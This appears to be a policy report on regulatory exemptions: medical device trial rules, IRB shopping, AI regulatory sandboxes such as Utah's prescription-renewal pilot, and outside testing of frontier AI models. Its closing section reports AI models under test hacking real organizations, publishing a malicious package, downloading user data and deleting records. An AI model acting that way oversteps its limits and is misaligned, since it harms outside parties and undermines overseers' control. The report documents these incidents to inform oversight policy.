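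The kind of product partly explains this. About three-quarters were for radiology, and a company can test scan-reading software on images a hospital already has, so a wrong answer in the test puts no patient at risk. When doctors use the software in a live study but confirm its findings with an established method, the exemption for diagnostic devices may apply.

These studies can measure how often software finds a fracture in stored images, but they provide less evidence about what happens when a tired doctor trusts the software and misses something. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8 percent of the devices it covered had no clinical testing, 68.6 percent had an analysis of existing clinical data, and 8.6 percent had a formal clinical trial.

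A company must apply for an IDE to test an AI system in patients if the system poses a significant risk, as a program that adjusted a life-supporting machine by itself probably would. Public trial registers list some of these studies, but nobody outside the FDA can count them all, because the agency still kept many IDEs secret in 2026. If the company and the IRB judge that AI software does not pose a significant risk in a study, the company does not have to apply, so even the FDA may have no record of the study.

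## Device testing as sales, review-board shopping and trials abroad

The rules for an investigational device exemption (IDE) bar a company from running its trial as a business and require an institutional review board (IRB) to examine the study before any patient joins. Both safeguards have had serious gaps. A company can also avoid the FDA's review of an early trial by running it in another country.

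### A million experimental lenses

An intraocular lens is a small clear disk that a surgeon puts into the eye after removing a cataract. British surgeons got the idea during the Second World War, when they noticed that bits of plastic cockpit canopy lay harmlessly in the eyes of injured pilots. Richey (1982), a federal judge, told this history in *Public Citizen Health Research v. Food & Drug Admin*, a case about the safety data on the lenses.

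Surgeons had used the lenses for years before the FDA had clear power over them. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reports that the House committee behind the 1976 device law cited dangerous eye infections after implant surgery as one reason to regulate devices. But Congress did not want patients to lose access during the studies. The law was meant to keep the lenses "reasonably available to qualified investigators", according to the FDA, quoted in Medtech Insight.

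The FDA therefore gave the lenses their own exemption rules in November 1977, more than two years before it finished the general ones. A surgeon recalls in EyeWorld's *50 Years of ASCRS Supplement* (2024) that each new lens had to meet targets for vision and complications in a core study. The company could also supply the lens to many other surgeons in an "adjunct" study. Every surgeon needed approval as an investigator.

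Surgeons implanted 177,503 intraocular lenses in the first 18 months, according to *Interim FDA Report on Intraocular Lenses* (Worthen, Boucher and colleagues, 1980). *The FDA report on intraocular lenses* (Stark and colleagues, 1983) reported that the total had passed one million by August 1982, with 409,000 implanted in the previous 12 months. The FDA approved the first lens for general sale only in December 1981, so most of these patients received a lens that was still officially experimental.

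### What the lens studies found

In *The Current Status of Intraocular Lenses*, Jaffe (1980) compared early results for four types of lens with results for patients who were eligible for a lens but chose cataract surgery without one. The types differ mainly in position. Anterior chamber lenses sit in front of the iris, posterior chamber lenses sit behind it, and the other two types attach to it.

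| Complication within six months | No lens | Anterior chamber | Iris-fixated | Iridocapsular | Posterior chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,132 | 6,650 | 14,360 | 5,722 | 1,182 |
| Swelling of the central retina | 3.2% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Retinal detachment | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Severe infection | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Dislocated lens | – | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

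Anterior chamber lenses caused the most concern. Patients who received them had a rate of retinal swelling 1.7 percentage points higher than patients without a lens, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Worthen and colleagues also found poorer vision with these lenses. In a trial with 191 patients in each group, a typical number for a recent high-risk device, about nine patients with the lens and six without would have had swelling, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

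The comparison had weaknesses. Patients chose whether to have a lens, which may explain why those without one had more retinal detachments. Jaffe wrote that the FDA study had carefully followed every operation, but the six-month figures cover only about 28,000 of the 177,503 lenses, partly because many of the operations were too recent. Posterior chamber lenses, which were gaining popularity by 1982, accounted for only 1,182 of the results.

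Stark and colleagues found that 85 percent of patients had vision of 20/40 or better a year after surgery, based on about 45,000 cases, less than 5 percent of the lenses implanted. A sample of that size would probably include several cases of a complication that struck one patient in 10,000. The FDA therefore did not need a million implants to judge the lenses, though the program's size made sense as a way to supply patients.

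### A trial that was also a market

Lens makers had more commercial freedom than the general IDE rules allow. They were "still able to market the devices" during the studies, Edwards (1983) wrote in the appeals court's opinion in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration*. Richey found that they advertised as much as the law allowed. When one company recalled some of its lenses, the judge treated the number already implanted as "sales information".

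The court case began because the FDA withheld safety records that Public Citizen's Health Research Group, a consumer organization, had requested in 1979, including about 3,000 reports of adverse reactions. Richey upheld most of the agency's refusals, including its refusal to release charts that broke down adverse reactions to ten companies' lenses by type. Competitors could have used the charts to learn, free of charge, which types were safer and concentrate on making those. This would have hurt the companies that had paid for the studies but helped patients.

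The appeals court rejected the FDA's broad definition of a trade secret, which could have covered almost any unpublished safety data. It still let the agency withhold most of the records as confidential commercial information. Patients and most surgeons therefore could not make the detailed comparison of the companies' safety records that the FDA could.

Many surgeons wanted the experimental status to end. In Chang (2014), a column in a surgeons' magazine, two of them complain about the paperwork and having to tell every patient that the lens was not FDA-approved. They took their case to Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah and credit him with breaking the deadlock over approvals, though one admits not knowing what Hatch said to the FDA.

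This was effective lobbying if the surgeons' account is right, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture. The surgeons asked the FDA to approve lenses that it had studied in many thousands of patients, and there is no evidence that approval harmed the public. According to FDA slides, the trial results also provided a published set of safety and effectiveness criteria for new lenses in 1983, which led to quicker approvals. The case does not involve jurisdiction shopping either, because every company dealt with the same federal agency.

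Congress had asked for wide access, so the adjunct studies did not depart from the law's intent, at least at first. One surgeon who helped the FDA design the study forms speculated to EyeWorld that heavier regulation could have delayed the lenses by a decade. General sale without a study would also have produced less evidence. As late as 1983, companies did not have to tell the FDA about deaths or injuries from devices on the market, according to GAO (1983).

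The length of the program is harder to defend. The FDA began to phase out adjunct studies only in 1988, more than six years after it approved the first lens. By then patients had approved alternatives, which weakened Congress's reason for giving them wide access to experimental models. The agency abolished the separate rules in 1997 because approved lenses were widely available, as it explained in *Investigational Device Exemptions; Intraocular Lenses* (1997).

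### Choosing the review board

Even under the general rules, officials have had trouble keeping devices within trial limits. In case studies of four investigational devices, the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, found that distribution of one had exceeded the approved plan. The institutional review boards responsible for overseeing such trials relied on what the trial's doctors told them, and had difficulty deciding whether a device posed a significant risk.

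A company can often choose which IRB makes that decision. Many boards belong to universities and hospitals, but others are independent businesses that charge a fee, usually paid by the company sponsoring the trial. A board that rejects too many studies or reviews them too slowly may lose customers to a more accommodating one. The choice of board matters most when a company says its device does not pose a significant risk, because the FDA receives no application if the board agrees.

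GAO tested the system with an undercover investigation that ended in March 2009. Its investigators invented a company, whose address was a mailbox, and a gel called Adhesiabloc that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. They based the gel on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. They then forged a medical license for a nonexistent researcher and sent a deliberately vague study plan to three independent IRBs.

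Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that one board had unanimously approved the study after asking for minor changes, such as a consent form that a fifth grader could read. In its minutes, the board described the product as "probably very safe", although it had not seen the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

The board also believed a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale, and so decided that no further risk assessment was needed. It did not check the FDA's public database, which would have shown no such clearance. Under FDA guidance, the gel would normally have been classed as a significant risk. The board's mistake would therefore have removed the FDA's review as well as weakening its own.

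The other two boards asked questions that the investigators could not answer. One wanted the results of the animal tests, and its staff later called the plan "junk". A member of the other said the plan was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But neither board questioned the forged license.

Coast IRB of Colorado was the board that approved the gel. Coast said in its defense that it had discovered the fraud and reported it to the authorities, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*. By then, it had already approved the study. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast announced in April that it would close.

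GAO also invented an IRB and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to an ongoing trial of invasive surgery, and five others inquired. HHS registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Three HHS employees handled about 600 registrations and related applications a month without checking whether the information in them was true. HHS officials told GAO that closer evaluation would not be worthwhile even if they had more staff.

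### How much IRB shopping is there?

The undercover test showed that a dangerous study could be approved, but not how often this happens, because GAO approached only three boards and chose ones with relatively light initial paperwork. It did not test university boards, which have their own conflict of interest because their employers want research money. Two of the three commercial boards did their job well, so a fee from the sponsor does not necessarily make a reviewer lenient.

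A company needs only one institutional review board (IRB) to approve its study. Suppose that one IRB in ten would approve a dangerous study, and that each decides independently. A company that approached seven IRBs would have a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of finding at least one that approved. A second application does not prove bad intent, though, because an honest company might also approach another IRB if the first was slow or misunderstood the study.

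An institutional review board (IRB) could look more closely at a study if it knew that another board had turned it down. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring companies to disclose earlier IRB reviews. It dropped the idea in 2006 because it saw too little evidence of review-board shopping to justify a rule, though such evidence is hard to find when nobody has to report a refusal.

Federal supervision of IRBs has remained limited. HHS oversees about 2,300 IRBs in the United States, and one of its agencies aims to make only three or four routine inspections a year, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). That agency and the FDA can also inspect a board when they suspect a problem.

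The report recommended that federal agencies look for ways to measure how well IRBs protect patients. According to JD Supra, it also examined how commercial review was becoming concentrated in two large for-profit companies. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) argued that private-equity ownership had worsened conflicts of interest. A board with fewer competitors may find it easier to refuse a customer, but a weakness in one large company's reviews would affect more trials. These concerns do not apply equally to the whole system, since university boards still reviewed most research on certain investigational drugs from 2012 through 2020.

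Choosing an IRB because it is lenient would be jurisdiction shopping. GAO showed that companies could do this, but not that real companies were doing it. There is less evidence of regulatory capture. HHS was not interested in checking registrations, which left patients less protected, but GAO did not report that the industry had lobbied against checks.

### Starting abroad

American companies have long been able to sell some devices abroad before the FDA approves them. Between October 1981 and March 1983, the FDA approved 376 devices for export and refused 13, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Policies and the Medical Devices Industry* (1984). Most devices that needed export approval lacked premarket approval in the United States. The importing country was supposed to consent, but the FDA also accepted a statement that the country had no law against importing the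 device.

Europe later became a popular place to launch high-risk devices. Under its 1990s rules, a company had to show that its device was safe and performed as intended, whereas the FDA also wanted evidence that it treated patients effectively. A catheter designed to remove blood clots might meet the European standard by removing them, even if nobody had shown that patients recovered better. The company also chose and paid the private organization that certified the device, called a notified body, which therefore had the same financial incentive to approve as a commercial IRB.

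Makower, Meer and Denend (2010) surveyed more than 200 device companies for *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*. For high-risk devices, they reported an average of 54 months from first contact with the regulator to approval in the United States, compared with 11 months in Europe. The survey had industry backing and relied on companies' own accounts, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Early trials moved abroad for similar reasons. The FDA often wanted extensive laboratory and animal tests before the first patient received a device, at a stage when the company was still changing the design.

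Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues examined the safety of this route in a 2016 study in the medical journal BMJ. They followed 309 heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that Europe had approved between 2005 and 2010. Regulators or companies later issued safety alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27 percent), compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 percent). After adjusting for differences between the devices, the researchers estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

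The study suggests that patients took on more risk where companies launched first, but it does not measure how many were hurt. An alert can concern a minor fault, and the researchers did not know how many people had received each device. The group approved first in Europe also included 103 devices that the United States had not approved. Companies may have taken their riskier products to Europe. If so, European review did not make those products more dangerous, but it still let them through.

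The same study found that doctors often lacked the evidence to judge new devices for themselves. Companies or researchers had published pivotal trial results for only 37 (49 percent) of 75 devices that represented a major innovation. Swanson and colleagues found a rate of 85 percent for recent American heart-device trials, but their figure covers only approved devices.

### The case for earlier access

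Waiting for stronger evidence can also lead to deaths. In 2007, Europe approved the first replacement heart valves that doctors could insert through a catheter, four years before the FDA approved one. Leon, Smith and colleagues (2010) tested such a valve in patients who were too ill for open-heart surgery. After a year, 30.7 percent of those who received the valve had died, compared with 50.7 percent of those who received standard care. That is one extra survivor for every five patients treated, so the delay probably shortened the lives of many Americans.

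Renal denervation is an example against early access. European doctors could buy the Symplicity device for years before the American trial with a sham control found no significant benefit. In both cases, it took a rigorous trial to find out whether early access had helped. Early access is easiest to defend when a disease is quickly fatal and has no good treatment, as was true for the patients who received the heart valves. It is harder to defend for a procedure meant to lower blood pressure, since patients can usually keep taking drugs while they wait.

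### The FDA and Europe change their rules

The FDA responded to the loss of early trials by making them easier to run in the United States. Guidance it completed in 2013 lets a company planning an early feasibility study postpone some laboratory tests if they would reveal little at that stage, and agree with the FDA in advance on how it may change the device. The FDA reports that the median time to full approval of an investigational device exemption fell from 442 days in 2011 to 30 days in 2015. Those figures cover all device trials, so the early feasibility program cannot account for the whole improvement.

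The EU, by contrast, adopted a stricter regulation in 2017 and began to apply it in May 2021. Companies now need stronger clinical evidence for high-risk devices, and governments supervise the notified bodies more closely. But there were too few notified bodies to handle the work quickly. In 2023 the EU gave companies until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to make many older devices comply.

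About half of the companies in a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, said they had made the EU a lower priority for the first approval of new devices, or would do so. The association wanted the EU to ease the regulation, and stated plans are weaker evidence than a count of actual launches. Still, the answers are consistent with the FDA's faster handling of trials and suggest Europe's old advantage had shrunk.

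Medical device companies' earlier preference for Europe is the sector's clearest case of jurisdiction shopping, because they could sell there with less evidence and said this affected their plans. The more recent shift toward the United States is more ambiguous, because a company that now goes to the FDA first may be avoiding a queue in Europe, and it still has to satisfy a demanding regulator.

Neither set of reforms is good evidence of regulatory capture. The EU tightened its rules at considerable cost to the industry. The FDA relaxed some of its demands partly to keep companies from leaving, so jurisdiction shopping can weaken regulation even without capture. In return, the agency gained supervision of trials that might otherwise have taken place abroad.

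## Regulatory sandboxes for AI

AI in general has no counterpart to the investigational device exemption. Governments that want companies to try AI products under relaxed rules have mostly set up regulatory sandboxes. The European Union requires its member states to have them, Utah and Texas have their own, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would create a federal one. Utah's program can be examined in the most detail because the state let a company's software begin renewing prescriptions in January 2026 and has published the contract and some results.

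### The European Union's sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. A company can develop, train and test a new system there for a limited time under a national authority's supervision. The European Commission circulated draft rules in December 2025. Under these rules, the company and the authority would first agree on goals, a timetable, methods and safeguards, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* Only systems not yet on the market would qualify.

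The AI Act still applies inside a sandbox, but authorities cannot fine a company for breaking it if the company follows their guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage to other people. Critics say this liability could keep developers away, though it gives companies a reason to test carefully.

When a sandbox test ends, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities, results and lessons. The company can use the report to help show that its system complies with the Act, so it has a commercial reason to finish the test properly. The public can read the report only if both the company and the authority agree. Each authority must also report every year to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on best practices, incidents and lessons, and publish at least a summary. Outsiders will therefore learn what officials concluded, but they may not get the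 records behind those conclusions. Article 57 does not define a common measure of exposure or harm, so results from two countries may be impossible to compare.

Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on people outside a sandbox. The company sends the national authority a plan and can usually start if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some police tests, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. It must also report serious incidents and tell the authority the final outcomes. These rules resemble those for the IDE, including the 30-day limit. But the IDE rules specify what doctors must record about each patient, whereas the records of an Article 60 test depend largely on the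 company's plan.

Few of these provisions have been tested in practice. National sandboxes were due in August 2026, but in May only one of the 27 member states had one running. The EU then adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Member states now have until August 2, 2027 to set up their sandboxes, and the AI Office may open an EU-level sandbox that gives smaller firms priority (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). The omnibus's extensions of real-world testing and sandbox access have applied since August 2, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*).

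The obligations for high-risk uses such as hiring now begin on December 2, 2027. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have only four months to learn from it before those obligations begin.

### Texas and the federal proposals

Texas created its sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licenses and approvals that state law normally requires. Applicants must assess the likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety. Participants report every quarter on the system's performance, what they are doing about its risks, and feedback from consumers and other affected people. The law does not specify which performance figures to include, so unless the department does, one company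 could report its error rate and another its response time.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. Companies would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for a total of up to ten years. They would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and the office would tell Congress each year which rules might deserve permanent change. Prompt reports would help officials stop a dangerous test, but like the federal crash reports for driverless cars, they would not show how much people had used the product.

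| Program | What it relaxes | What the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox | Fines under the AI Act | Results, which the authority summarizes in an exit report |
| EU real-world testing | Requirements that a high-risk system must normally meet before use | A plan, serious incidents and final outcomes |
| Utah | State rules named in each agreement | Monthly figures named in each agreement |
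| Texas | State licenses and approvals | Quarterly updates on performance, risks and feedback |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal rules named in each waiver | Harmful incidents within 72 hours |

Two months before Cruz's bill, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence" where researchers and companies could quickly deploy and test AI tools "while committing to open sharing of data and results". That commitment would have gone further than anything in the EU, Utah or Texas programs. But the plan did not provide a budget or a deadline, or explain which data participants would have to share.

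The closest follow-up to the plan came in December 2025, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on measurement and testing, announced two AI centers with the nonprofit research organization MITRE. The centers have a narrower scope, covering manufacturing and the protection of critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, and they do not waive any rules. The same month, the FDA announced a pilot that lets makers of certain digital health devices supply them to Medicare patients without first meeting some of the usual requirements, while the makers collect data on how the devices perform. The pilot resembles a sandbox, but the companies report to the FDA, whereas the plan described open sharing.

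### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates a separate "regulatory mitigation agreement" with each company, and the agency that normally regulates the activity must also sign. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The law requires the office to audit participants and report its findings to the legislature every year.

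The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed its first clinical agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The state published the signed text under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

Utah law normally requires a licensed professional to authorize a prescription. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's software when it renews a prescription, or against the doctors whose names appear on those renewals. The software may renew existing prescriptions for about 190 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients can still sue if the software harms them.

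To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

Utah can waive only its own laws, so the pilot also depends on federal regulators not intervening. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

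The agreement set out three phases of checks. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would review each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would review every renewal afterward. From then on, they would check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Doctronic had to report monthly how many requests the software accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It also had to send complaints and a random sample of cases with names removed. These figures give the state a good measure of exposure. The measure of harm is much weaker, because the company had to report only the harmful outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement did not require anyone to contact patients later, so if a patient went to the hospital with a side effect and told nobody at Doctronic, the reports would not include it.

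The agreement also listed what to measure in each phase but did not set a score that the software had to reach. Its safety protocol was Doctronic's own proposal, attached to the contract with marketing language that included a claim to have built "the world's best artificial intelligence health assistant". As evidence, the proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. The study did not test prescription renewals, and its authors included Doctronic's two founders.

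Utah had not committed to stopping the pilot in any specific situation, and no particular error rate or injury would stop it automatically. If Doctronic broke the terms, the state could demand more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and cancel the agreement if the plan was inadequate. Either side could also end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

The first phase was also small. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 83 by the rule of three. Another 1,000 renewals without a dangerous one would lower that upper bound to about 1 in 417, which is still high for a service meant to handle routine refills across a state.

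### What the first results measure

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot of Doctronic's prescription refill software. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results (ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). Without that review, about one in 15 of all requests would have gone to the pharmacy even though a doctor wanted more information first.

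A second doctor then looked at the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved of 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The software referred the remaining 28 percent of requests to a doctor. Doctors considered 69 percent of those referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious.

These results are encouraging about the software's judgment. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board, describes doctors as agreeing with the software about as often as with each other. But the 97 percent figure is biased upward. The second doctor saw only cases where the first had hesitated, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have given the second doctor a sample of the renewals the first approved.

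The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information its software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about an important symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing. The American College of Physicians wrote in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. By then, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had discussed whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The slides list better record requirements among the pilot's improvements. Officials also started an independent review of Doctronic's data.

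The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic analyzed cases in which a doctor and the software disagreed and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

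The office acknowledged that it lacked robust evidence of benefits. It had agreed with Doctronic to collect core safety data first and economic and health outcomes later. That order makes sense for protecting patients, but it meant the early data could not show whether more people kept taking their medicine, which was the main reason for the pilot.

### How Utah changed the terms

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had launched. In April it asked for an immediate suspension, arguing that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day because doctors were still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). It said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the board to examine the data. The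 board and the office have since formed a working group.

The state later made it harder for the software to leave the first phase. At first, the software could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move. Utah also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

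Newer agreements fix some of the first one's weaknesses. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98 percent agreement with doctors in its first 250 cases and 99 percent in the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Nolla Health's software can prescribe acne creams, but two doctors must approve each prescription at first. To advance, it needs at least 95 percent agreement and no missed mandatory safety stops. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which triggers an immediate return to full review by doctors.

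The state's definition of agreement could decide whether a company passes. Doctronic's 91 percent figure would miss both Nolla's and Legion's thresholds, while its 97 percent figure would meet only Nolla's.

In October 2026 Utah announced more health pilots with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In late November the office posted draft legislation on clinical AI for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft would sort systems into three classes. An assistive system only advises a clinician. A directive system acts under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the result, and an autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

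This is a rare case of a test program leading to a draft law within about a year. It is less clear how much the data contributed, since officials could have drawn up those three classes without any results from Doctronic. They would need such results to set the error rate above which a system must return to full review.

### What financial sandboxes showed

Much of the case for AI sandboxes rests on experience in finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016 for companies with new financial products. A study first published as a working paper by the Bank for International Settlements found that participants raised about 15 percent more capital after they entered than comparable companies did.

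That result suggests the sandbox helped young companies, but it is little evidence of how their customers fared. Investors may have thought that a company with a regulator's attention was more likely to get a license or faced less legal uncertainty. Either would make the company a better investment even if its product were no safer. A lender could raise money more easily after a sandbox test and still charge customers fees they did not understand.

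To measure consumer safety, researchers would need to know how many people used the tested products, how many lost money or complained, and how customers of similar products outside the sandbox fared. There is little evidence of this kind. There is also little on what regulators learned, which researchers could study by tracing rule changes to particular tests. The Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2017 that about 90 percent of the companies that finished testing in its first group were moving toward a wider launch, but this figure also measures business success rather than consumer safety.

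### Predicted and documented harms

Supporters want regulators to learn before they legislate. Utah's office says that its pilots show whether a rule needs updating and how. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) also argues that established interest groups can fight each new exemption in the legislature, and that Utah avoided this by giving one office a general power to grant waivers. Doctors are one such group, since AI prescription renewals could take some of their work, but the medical board's safety objections could still be right.

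The most serious prediction is that patients will be hurt. Public Citizen (2026) warned that prescription renewals often require judgment about overdue lab tests, new side effects or drug interactions. No serious injury from the Utah pilot appeared in the state's early reports, but this is limited evidence of safety because follow-up of patients was weak.

Critics have better evidence that states grant waivers without adequate measurement. Utah started its first clinical pilot with no required score and no plan to contact patients afterward. In a March commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who advises the state on health AI, considered some of the safeguards meaningful, including the doctors' reviews and the automatic referral of complex cases (Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). But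 she noted that there was little evidence before launch.

Waivers for individual companies can also lead to favoritism, as the Foundation for American Innovation concedes. It suggests replacing them over time with waivers for any company that meets a set performance standard. Utah set numerical thresholds for Legion that Doctronic's contract lacked, probably because officials had learned from the first agreement. There is no evidence that they favored Doctronic improperly. The state's terms became stricter after outsiders objected, which also counts against regulatory capture. In Europe, critics worry that small firms will lack the lawyers to use a sandbox even when entry is free, but so few sandboxes are open that this remains a prediction.

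Competition among jurisdictions is also mostly a prediction. EU countries could compete for companies by supervising them lightly, but they can hardly have done so yet, because they have only one working sandbox among them. In the United States, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox" and was friendly to technology, but also because officials there cared about data. Doctronic has since talked to regulators in Arizona.

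Doctronic went where the rule was lighter, but this is weak evidence of jurisdiction shopping because states that require a human prescriber did not offer it a stricter version of the same test.

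## How frontier AI models are tested by outsiders today

American law does not require a permit to release a frontier AI model, so outsiders mostly test these models on terms the developers have accepted. Testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organizations' computers. That autumn, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

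### The government institutes

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, access to major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in 2023, also tests models by agreement with developers. When founded, neither institute had the legal power to demand access to a model or forbid its release.

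In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private laboratories, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, so OpenAI decided how much of each finding to include.

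The American institute, CAISI, has had a less settled year than these agreements suggest. Transformer's April 2026 newsletter, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, reported that CAISI was about to get a new director, Chris Fall.

### What European and Californian law require

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, to reduce the risks they find, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases. The Act also empowers the European Commission, from August 2026, to fine these companies and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the strongest legal power over a release described here, but it covers only the European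 market, and companies can launch a model without the Commission's approval.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law does not require outside testing or let the state block a model.

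The definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, and models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls. So if a model under test breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to unreleased models where the danger is that they might get around human oversight. It therefore doesn't cover much of what happens before release.

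### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI was the first to disclose a serious incident in 2026. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own logs, according to Willison (2026). On July 30 Anthropic reported that it had found three incidents in a search of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models.

The incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the exercises. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard when testers want to measure a model's full ability. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*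 (2026) reports that the models needed only basic hacking techniques.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. It published a fuller account in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | What it did | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | July |
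| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | July |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real | July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it could not abort its task | September |

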